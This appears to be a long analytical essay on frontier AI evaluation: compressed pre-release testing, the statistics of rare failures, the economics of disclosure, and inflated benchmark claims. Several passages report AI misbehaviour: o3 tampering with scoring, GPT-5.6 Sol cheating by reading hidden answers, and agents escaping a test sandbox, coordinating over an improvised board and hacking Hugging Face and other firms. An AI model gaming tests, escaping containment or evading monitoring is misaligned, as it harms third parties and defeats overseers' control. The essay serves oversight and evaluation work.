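Part of the big drop between GPT-4o and o1-preview may reflect a change in what the figures measure. A group of 100 people who look for faults in their spare hours needs months, while METR runs a fixed set of tasks that can finish in days. Among METR's own entries for OpenAI models, the time rose from six days in 2024 to three weeks in 2025, a period that includes the month in which the Financial Times reported the cuts. METR's access also improved. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model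 and whether the results could mislead, which METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called a big step forward. The UK institute's entries for Anthropic fell from about a week to three working days, but there are only three of them, too few to show a trend.

For comparison, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most types of serious risk and most test methods. Of the later entries, only GPT-5 comes close. METR received it four weeks before launch and worked on it for three weeks.

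In July 2026, some testers told reporters that they were getting days instead of weeks to test models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also reports that they often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. Reaching the cap early can further reduce the time they have for testing. These testers are anonymous, but their complaint fits the table, where testing periods of about a week have been common since early 2025.

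Few developers publish testing times, and miclchen warns that the models with stated periods may not be typical of the industry. The table has nothing from Meta, SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer, and some companies publish their system cards late or not at all. The figures also exclude the time that developers' own staff spend on tests, though they do most of the work. A company with a long testing period has good reason to advertise it, so those that publish nothing are probably not doing much better than those in the table, but that is a guess.

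### What a short period leaves out

When time is short, testers usually cut back first on elicitation, or getting a model to show its full ability, because it takes repeated attempts. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator that looks for deception, received Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before its release. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop.

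One slow kind of elicitation is to give a model extra training on a dangerous task, as a determined criminal might, and see how well it does. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, has questioned whether the company fully keeps its commitment to do this with its best models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave such a result only for the older GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development, security tests come under pressure*.

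A short period also makes it hard to test the version that customers will get. METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model. It received one checkpoint on November 4, 2025 and another on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI told METR that the second was the final version. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. It therefore had two days between the warning and that report, which readers could not have learned from the stated period of "two weeks" without the log.

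Other tests depend on people, so adding computers does little to speed them up. To learn whether a model helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work, researchers have to recruit volunteers, give the model to some of them, let everyone work for days or weeks, and compare the groups. A developer that allows only a week for testing must rely on written questions instead, and a model that can answer questions about laboratory work may not help anyone do it.

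Lastly, someone has to fix what the tests find and check that the fix works. Before launching GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI changed the model's safeguards to address a weakness. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK institute could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI reported that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed the fix, which may well be true, but the institute could not confirm it.

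### How many trials are enough?

Detecting rare failures takes many trials. Suppose a model fails each trial independently with probability p. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n.

After 300 trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. After 3,000 clean trials it is about 0.1%, so the testers still can't exclude a rate of 0.09%. At that rate, a model that handles ten million such requests a week would fail 9,000 times.

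If each trial takes an hour and a shared connection lets a tester run 20 at once, 300 trials take 15 hours, 3,000 take a little over six days, and 30,000 take about nine weeks. With one week, the tester can get the bound down to about 0.1% but not to 0.01%.

Common failures are much easier to catch. If a model fails 5% of the time, 60 trials will reveal at least one failure about 95% of the time. So a short test can be enough to stop a model with an obvious fault, but it gives the developer little evidence about whether the model has a rare and disastrous one.

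The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, which is seldom true. METR caught o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of its attempts overall, but in one task, which was to make a program run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. A tester who left out that task would have had a much better opinion of o3. At a steady failure rate of 1%, 24 trials would produce no failures 79% of the time.

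Small numbers of runs also limit what testers can conclude about capability. METR set GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two programming projects that would each take a skilled person more than 20 hours, and the model failed all five attempts at each. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for only five attempts, but the exact formula shows that these results are still consistent with a success rate of up to 45% on each project. METR had other evidence for judging the model low-risk, including its results on a large set of shorter tasks.

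### The developers' reply

OpenAI said in 2025 that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes its testing of safeguards as more intensive than for any earlier release. It spent over 700,000 GPU hours, measured in hours of work by an A100 (an older Nvidia chip), on an automatic search for ways to defeat the safeguards. With 10,000 such chips, that search would take about three days, so a developer can do far more testing in a week than it could in 2023.

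But automation hardly speeds up tests that need volunteers in a laboratory, though it helps a great deal with repeated runs. An automatic search also tends to find the kinds of weakness that its designers thought of, and outsiders are useful partly because they think of others. The figure of 700,000 hours measures effort and does not show how many weaknesses remain.

Another reply is that testing now happens throughout training. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company gave outside groups early checkpoints of GPT-5. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes regression testing for its latest model, in which OpenAI repeats attacks that worked in earlier tests. This is a good argument, because if a developer tests every few weeks and each new model is a small step from the last, there is less left to find in the final test. METR considered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a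 small step, and two weeks may have been reasonable for it. The argument is weaker when training changes the model after the early tests, and the late warning about a bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that developers don't always know which version an outsider is testing. Small steps also add up, so a developer that gives each of six small steps a short test must at some point ask whether the sixth model is still close to the one that had a long test.

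Developers also release models in stages and keep testing as they go. The system card for the limited preview of GPT-5.6 describes testing that continued during the preview, and OpenAI promised to reproduce and repair each reported weakness. Staged access limits the number of people who can misuse a model while the developer keeps testing it. It works less well for developers of open-weight models, who can't take back a model once people have downloaded it. Testing after launch also can't inform the decision to launch. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on March 12, when customers had already been using the model for five weeks. Such a review may still improve the next report.

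More time would not solve every problem. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version without the usual guard rails, and access to the model's raw written reasoning. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure robust. An extra month would not have settled how to score a model that reads the hidden answers, though it might have let METR build tasks that are harder to cheat on.

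### Harm before release

All the periods in the table end on launch day, but a model can cause harm before then. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face took place during an internal security test at OpenAI. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* describes how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. One of the agents' models was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, according to Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, was more capable and had not been released.

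According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI team noticed around the end of May that agents were reaching the internet without permission and that one was using an improvised message board. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. The agents also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into a user's account at another service.

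A longer testing period would not have prevented the breach, because the test itself caused it. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off. A developer may have good reason to do that when it wants to see a model's full ability, but then the test environment has to be secure. More weeks of the same test would have given the agents more chances to get out. The breach is therefore much better evidence that OpenAI tested carelessly than that it tested for too short a time.

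Competition may have contributed to the breach. Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had used "increasingly aggressive training methods in its race against Anthropic" and had heard warnings that a hacking incident could follow. That would link the race to the breach quite directly, but Newport's account is second-hand. The people who decided to let the evaluation run on June 27 may have been in a hurry, or they may have misread an alert.

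Anthropic also disclosed in July that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests, without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models AI developers use internally "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, concludes that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", since a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal tests. He and some other evaluators want outsiders to test models during training, which would also ease the rush before launch.

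METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, the day before the alert. It counted OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use among the reassuring signs, but cautioned that an ordinary pre-release test can't establish whether models are learning to evade that monitoring, because this takes deep access to a company's internal systems. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR now proposes to examine developers' internal incidents and whether their agents could do serious harm inside the company without being caught, neither of which is tied to a launch date.

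## Why does competition reward exaggerated claims?

Competition rewards exaggeration when a slightly better-looking result brings much more business and buyers can't easily check it. Both conditions often hold for frontier AI. Economists have a good argument that exaggeration should fail because sensible buyers allow for a seller's motives, but it depends on conditions that AI developers' claims mostly don't meet.

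### Why silence should count against a seller

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the argument with a box of apples. Buyers can see from its size that the box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague or say nothing, but he may not lie. If he claims "at least six", buyers conclude he has exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If he says nothing, they assume the box is empty. He therefore does best to reveal the exact number, even if it is low and he has no competitors.

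When there are many sellers, the one with the best product reveals its quality to stand out. The seller with the second-best product is then the best of those still silent, so it does the same, and so on until only the worst is silent. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't misstate them. Buyers assume that anything he conceals is unfavourable, so he conceals nothing that matters to them.

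If AI claims worked this way, a developer would gain nothing by leaving a poor benchmark score out of its launch announcement, and nobody would need a law to make it publish the score.

Real buyers may be less suspicious than unravelling theory assumes. *Failure of Unravelling Theory?* (2021) reports an experiment in which researchers sent employers 12,301 job applications and varied what each one revealed about the applicant's degree result. The employers' responses did not support the theory. Hiring a graduate differs from buying an AI model, but employers are practised at reading applications, and a degree result is easier to interpret than most of what appears in a system card.

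### What AI buyers don't know

Grossman assumes that buyers know the seller has counted the apples. Dye identifies this as a key assumption in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, because buyers can punish silence only if they know that the seller is withholding something. In earlier work, which *Certification Design with Common Values* summarises, Dye showed that if some sellers have no information about their own product, sellers of poor products can keep quiet and pass for uninformed ones.

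AI developers can also leave out bad results. If a system card has no result for a dangerous capability, the result may have been alarming, or nobody may have run the test. A shorter testing period makes it more believable that nobody ran the test, so a bad result is easier to hide.

Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then shows them the most favourable ones, and they assume the rest are no better than the weakest one he showed. Suppose a developer runs its model on 20 benchmarks and publishes only the five best scores. If each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 60 and 80, all 20 will average about 70, but the published five will average about 77. A reader who knows there were 20 tests can allow for this, but one who thinks there were only five will overrate the model by about seven points, even though every published score is true.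 Milgrom suggested studying sellers who hold an unknown amount of data, but did not pursue the idea.

Grossman's argument also requires that buyers can check a claim at almost no cost, as they can by weighing a diamond. AI results can be expensive to produce and to repeat. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 critical studies of benchmarks and cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on ARC-AGI. Repeating that test under the same conditions would have cost a similar amount.

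The rules for AI tests are also loose. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares these tests with university entrance exams, which are supervised. An AI team can train its model on the test questions, submit as many attempts as it likes, or report only some of its results, often without breaking any current norm.

Finally, Grossman's apples are easy to rank because all buyers prefer more of them. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains that the argument can fail when a seller is unsure what its audience wants. A programmer, a hospital and an investor want different things from an AI model, so a developer whose model is good at programming but poor at medicine can publish the programming score and call the model the best. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which patients can't verify because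 it isn't clear what "best" means.

Dranove and Jin's (2010) review of this research, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, adds that some bad news harms a whole industry. Cigarette makers were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some brands were less harmful, because the news could reduce demand for every brand. This pattern fits AI less well, since some leaders of frontier developers openly warn of disaster.

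### When everyone expects exaggeration

Buyers who can't check a claim can still discount it, as experienced readers of launch announcements probably do. But this doesn't remove the motive to exaggerate, and it penalises honest sellers.

Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, analysed an employee whose future pay depends on how able employers think he is, which gives him a motive to influence what they learn about him. Heinsalu's corrigendum (2018) fixed some mathematical errors in the model but left its results much the same.

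Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, applied the idea to managers who raise this year's profits at the expense of later ones. Investors expect this and subtract the expected boost from reported profits, so they aren't fooled. Managers do it anyway because investors would subtract the same amount from an honest report. Economists call this signal jamming. Stein compared it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

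In a simplified, hypothetical model, a developer gains b for each extra point it reports. If it inflates its score by a points, it loses k × a²/2 in staff time and risk of embarrassment. Inflating slightly more adds b per point to the gain and k × a per point to the loss, so the developer stops when the two are equal, at a = b/k.

If k is 2, the developer inflates its score by 2 points when b is 4 and by 4 points when b is 8. Suppose that b is 8 and the model's true score is 70. Buyers see 74, subtract the 4 points of inflation they expect, and arrive at 70. The developer has spent 16 on exaggeration, and buyers end up with the true score. If it had reported 70, buyers would have read this as 66, and it would have lost 4 points' worth of business, or 32, which is twice what it spent on exaggerating.

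These buyers reach the right answer only because they know how much to subtract. Suppose that half the developers have scruples or cautious lawyers, and that k is 8 for them. With b still at 8, these cautious developers inflate by 1 point while the others inflate by 4. Buyers who can't tell them apart might subtract the average, 2.5. They would then rate a cautious developer's model at 68.5 and another developer's at 71.5, though both deserve 70. Wohnig and colleagues complain of a similar problem in benchmarking, where well-funded teams can game the tests while more cautious researchers underreport.

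Competition rewards exaggeration through b. One more point would be worth little if customers and investors divided their money roughly in proportion to quality. But if most of the money and attention goes to whoever is in first place, one more point can be worth a great deal to a developer that is almost there and nearly nothing to one that is far behind. The race on Epoch AI's index is close enough that several developers are near the top at once.

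However, the managers in Stein's model have no rivals. They inflate profits because they care about today's share price, so a company with no competitors would still have some reason to exaggerate to investors. Rivals can even help by exposing each other's inflated scores, which raises k.

Stein's model also suggests a link between inflated claims and short tests. The managers in it raise profits by cutting spending that outsiders can't easily identify, and are less likely to cut spending on factories and equipment, which the accounts show clearly. Safety testing is also hard for outsiders to see, so a developer that wants to look good this month may take staff and computing power from its safety tests and use them to improve its scores.

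Buyers may also take years to learn how much to discount sellers' claims. *Markets for Rhetorical Services* describes Dr. Shoop's Restorative, an American tonic that its maker advertised in pamphlets full of outright lies. The pamphlets worked at first, but customers learned that any firm could make fantastic claims whatever the quality of its product. They became so sceptical that the advertising market essentially collapsed until after the First World War. Sellers who exaggerate early can keep what they earn, while everyone bears the loss of trust, so no single seller has much reason to prevent it.

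### Pressures inside a company

In these models, a company acts like one person. In a real company, the people who run the tests may not be the ones who write the announcement or choose the launch date, and they can face quite different pressures.

A developer may choose its launch date in response to a rival's announcement. Staff then have to make claims about whatever they had time to test. The anonymous accounts of GPT-4o's launch describe part of this. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote about the company under his own name in *Reflections on OpenAI*. He helped build Codex, a programming agent. Gizmodo's *An Engineer's Diary Reveals the Human Cost* reports that Codex went from the first line of code to a public launch in seven weeks. French-Owen worked until 11 or midnight most nights and called it probably the hardest he had worked in nearly a decade. OpenAI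 was clearly in a hurry, but a short schedule doesn't show that a rival's date determined it or that anyone overstated what Codex could do.

Staff whose managers judge them by benchmark scores are in much the same position as Holmström's employee. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he added that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

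LeCun was leaving to start his own AI company, so he had some reason to be harsh about Meta, but he was also admitting something embarrassing about a company where he had worked for more than a decade. His account makes it likely that the scores misled people. Pressure on staff to produce high scores is a plausible explanation for the fudging, but his remarks do not establish it. Zuckerberg's reaction may have taught Meta's staff that fudging can damage their careers, which would make them less likely to do it again.

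Marketing staff may also edit what technical staff write, but there is little evidence of this. Dataconomy's *A former engineer reveals what it's really like inside OpenAI* (2025) relays the engineer French-Owen's description of OpenAI as a secretive company that watches social media and may respond when a post goes viral. He quotes a friend's remark that "this company runs on twitter vibes". Public reaction evidently matters a good deal at OpenAI, but this doesn't show that marketing staff change technical findings.

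French-Owen also thinks critics are wrong to see OpenAI as uncommitted to safety, and he wishes it would publish more of its safety work. If he is right, OpenAI has been withholding good news, which Grossman's seller would never do. OpenAI may have done this out of secrecy, for lack of time, or because it believed few customers would read the work, so outsiders can't assume that whatever a developer leaves out is bad.

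Developers may also time the release of a new capability to help them raise money. In Stein's model, managers care more about today's share price when they have little cash and must soon sell new shares. This gives a reason to expect such timing from frontier developers, which need enormous amounts of capital. Stein also notes that a start-up's current earnings reveal little about its future. Investors in a young AI company may therefore rely more on its AI models' scores, which would give the company more reason to inflate those scores than its profits. For AI companies, this is still only theory. The terms of private funding deals are rarely public, and a model released just before a funding round may simply have been ready then.

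### Lies, selection, optimism and puffery

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scored 77 and is the best available, when a fair test would give it 70. The overstatement could have several causes, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

If the developer is lying, someone at the company knows the real figure, and there are probably records of it. Penalties can then work, as long as an investigator can get the records or an employee can safely report what happened.

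A reported score of 77 may be the average of only the five best results out of 20. A law against lying doesn't prevent this. Grossman and Milgrom both assumed that sellers never lie, and asked how much of the truth they would tell. It would be better to require developers to list their tests in advance and publish every result. But having to publish everything can lead developers to test less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might study side effects less if it had to disclose all its findings. The rule would therefore also need to set a minimum amount of testing.

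The developer may also sincerely believe the figure. Milgrom's paper includes a model of this problem, which economists call the winner's curse. When several companies bid for the right to drill for oil, each makes an honest estimate of what the oil is worth. The company that overestimates the most tends to win, so the winner usually pays too much unless it allows for this effect. A developer that picks the best of several versions of a model can make the same mistake. If it has ten versions whose true score is 70, and its tests are typically off by about 2 points, the highest score will be about 73. A team that launches this version and reports 73 doesn't know it has made an error, so the threat of a fine won't correct it, but a fresh test of the chosen version usually will.

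Calling a model "the best available" is puffery, meaning praise too vague for anyone to check. At launch, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the world's most intelligent model, which comes close to puffery, though scores accompanied the claim. In Grossman's model, buyers treat a claim that the seller won't guarantee as if the seller had said nothing, but not all buyers are so careful. Buyers can ask what the developer measured and which rivals it compared. If the developer answers, it has made a claim that others can test.

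By LeCun's account, every Llama 4 score could have been a real result from some model, but the table would still have misled anyone who thought one model had produced them all. Whether Meta lied depends on what it told readers about the models it had tested.

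## How are performance results made to look better than they are?

Developers can make a model look better than it is without inventing numbers. They can test many versions and publish the best score, test one version and release another, choose favourable settings, or train on material too close to the test. They can also overstate the model's part in a scientific discovery. Among the best-known cases, Meta's handling of Llama 4 comes closest to proven misconduct. Most of the others involve choices that developers did not clearly disclose, or honest disagreement about how to measure a model.

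### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores. The gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. On the usual scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes, and a 100-point lead about 64%.

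In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about two million of these contests. They found that some developers had tested several unreleased versions of a model on the site at once and published only the score of the version they preferred. They traced 27 versions tested between January and March 2025 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. Including a separate leaderboard for models that read images, Meta's total was 43. They found no unreleased versions from academic groups.

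This practice inflates scores through the winner's curse, because the version with the highest score is often just the luckiest. Suppose that all of a developer's versions are equally good, and that luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average error of the best score then grows with the number of versions:

| Versions tested | Average error of the best score |
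|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Going from one version to ten adds about 15 points, but the next 17 versions add only about five more.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of luck by entering the same model twice. The two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, made by the AI company Cohere, scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10, so the table's assumption is realistic for a model with that many votes. LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap was within the expected statistical noise. That is true, but a developer that can choose which score to publish can use this noise to get a higher rank.

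Real versions also differ in quality, so some of the gain is genuine. If the versions' true skill varies as much as luck does, the highest-scoring of ten will appear about 22 points better than the average version, and half of that advantage will be real. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that luck alone would seldom produce. LMArena defends testing before release on this ground, arguing that "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". But the site can only identify the version its voters like best, which may not be the best at programming or medicine.

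The two sides disagree about the size of the effect, and neither estimate is fully convincing. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena points out that the simulation depends on a spread of scores the researchers chose. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as users cast new votes.

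LMArena is right that new votes correct the error. If 3,000 votes overrate a model by 11 points and users then cast 3,000 more, the combined score will be about 5.5 points too high. But the error is largest at launch, when the model gets the most attention from customers and journalists. LMArena used to announce a model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing, so a launch-day score could be based largely on the votes the developer had used to pick the model. After the criticism, LMArena planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel.

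Private testing can also give a developer material for training. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one version to testing three, the share of the site's questions they received rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from none to 70%, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote. The experiment does show that a developer with more of the site's data can prepare for this style of question, but not how much it would gain on the site itself.

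Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. LMArena needs developers to keep submitting models. It says that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer may submit as many as LMArena has capacity for, and that it helped Cohere test nine in early 2025. By that account, Meta broke no rule, but people who looked up Meta's rank could not see how many versions it had submitted.

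The timing of some entries suggests that rivalry encouraged the practice. An experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on November 14, 2024, OpenAI took it on November 20, and another Gemini version took it back the next day. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that a developer could top the leaderboard twice in a week without testing several versions at once. Google might instead have had a finished version waiting, but in either case it was able to respond to OpenAI within a day.

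### Testing one model and releasing another

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. Users were confused because they found it worse than some lower-ranked models. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a likely reason is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

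A developer can fill a table of results with scores from different versions of a model, choosing the best version for each test. Suppose one version scores 80 for conversation and 60 for programming, while another scores 60 and 80. If the developer publishes only the two scores of 80, both are real, but readers will wrongly think they can get a single model that scores 80 on both tests.

Yann LeCun said that Llama 4's results had been "fudged a little bit". Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that Meta had earlier denied inflating the scores with an internal version of the model. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had blamed differences between cloud services for other people's failure to reproduce its results. Those differences could explain why the same model worked better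 on some services than on others, but not why Meta entered a different version on the Arena.

LeCun's remark contradicts the company's denial, but it doesn't show which scores came from which version, so we can't use it to work out how much the published results differed from the released model's. A more serious allegation is that Meta trained Llama 4 on reworded test questions. Wohnig and colleagues mention this only as an allegation, and LeCun's remark about using different models doesn't confirm it.

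OpenAI's o3 is a milder case of the same problem. OpenAI previewed the model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, found that the released model performed significantly worse than the preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. OpenAI said it had optimised the released version for cost and speed, Candid.Technology reports.

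Changing a model before release is sensible, and showing a prototype is not dishonest. But the preview's scores attracted attention for four months before customers could try the weaker final version. A developer that expects to make such changes can say so when it announces the scores, and test the model again at release.

### Choosing favourable settings

Even when a developer tests the model it sells, the harness and other settings can greatly change the score. The clearest recent example is GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people.

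ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the history when it grows too long. ARC Prize ran Astra with different amounts of reasoning:

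| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at its lowest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter than at its highest with the Standard harness. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 with the Standard harness. Keeping its earlier reasoning available evidently helped Astra far more than extra reasoning on each move.

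According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. A company choosing between developers needs Standard results, or results from a test in which every model has its own developer's features. Provider Adapter results may be more useful to a company that has already chosen OpenAI.

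OpenAI had argued for the second approach before Astra's launch. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), it explained that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and it lost the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's own products use the changed settings, so it could fairly complain that the official test underrated its models.

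OpenAI's launch table for Astra is harder to defend. It listed Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, although the two lower scores came from the Standard harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run with changed settings, but did not mention that the other models had not. It had known since July that the same changes tripled Sol's score on the public games, so it had good reason to expect the table to overstate Astra's lead.

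On equal terms, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the unequal comparison spread widely, including in TNW's own launch coverage, which repeated it without a caveat. It adds that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness Nvidia built. Nvidia's result is not directly comparable with OpenAI's, but it suggests that a near-perfect score reflects the harness as much as the model.

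Developers can also claim more than a test score supports. OpenAI launched Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". ARC Prize considers Astra a major advance but writes that it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world. This problem is common. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which either used a contested definition of the ability they were meant to measure or did not define it.

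OpenAI's launch table did include results unfavourable to Astra. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Astra scored 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Readers had to go beyond the opening of the announcement to see why a rival might dispute OpenAI's claim to have the world's most intelligent model.

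OpenAI also changed some figures after publishing the announcement. Forlini compared archived copies of the page from September 3, 2026. Astra's listed rate on an internal hallucination test, where lower is better, went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's listed score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and is now back at 87.8%.

Some of OpenAI's score changes made Astra look worse by comparison. OpenAI raised two Anthropic models' scores on a health benchmark, one by 1.5 points and the other by 1.9. It also raised Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, which made Astra's improvement over Sol look smaller. The 11.5% score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy, and the page now shows 5.5% again.

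OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate of the models' performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised, because the model version, harness and grading often change in the last days before a launch. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get a higher score. They said this is quick and helps with marketing.

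The hardest tier of FrontierMath has 43 problems, two of them public, so each of the other 41 is worth about 2.4 percentage points. Fable 5.1's drop of almost ten points was therefore a difference of only four problems, which a different harness or a few unlucky attempts could easily have caused.

Readers can't make the same calculation for the hallucination test because, as Reuel and Hardy found, OpenAI's system card did not give the number of questions. Chance could easily produce a 2.2-point difference between two runs of a 200-question test, but would almost never do so with 2,000 questions. Sol's rate on the same test also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%, before returning to its original value. Since both models improved together, a temporary change in how OpenAI ran or graded the test seems more likely than a search for a lucky result for Astra. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the number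 of questions and the reason for each change.

### Privileged access, contamination and faulty tests

A developer that has seen a test can train a model on its questions or on very similar ones. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, where many tests are available. Wohnig and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 filled in hidden answers from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, in 57% of cases, well above the rate expected from guessing. This is a sign that GPT-4's training data contained material from the test, though it doesn't show that OpenAI included it on purpose.

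FrontierMath was meant to avoid this by using new, unpublished mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on it, while other models had scored less than 2%, as Fortune (2025) reported. Readers then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the benchmark's problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Under their agreement, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's role. Epoch AI asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received it shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

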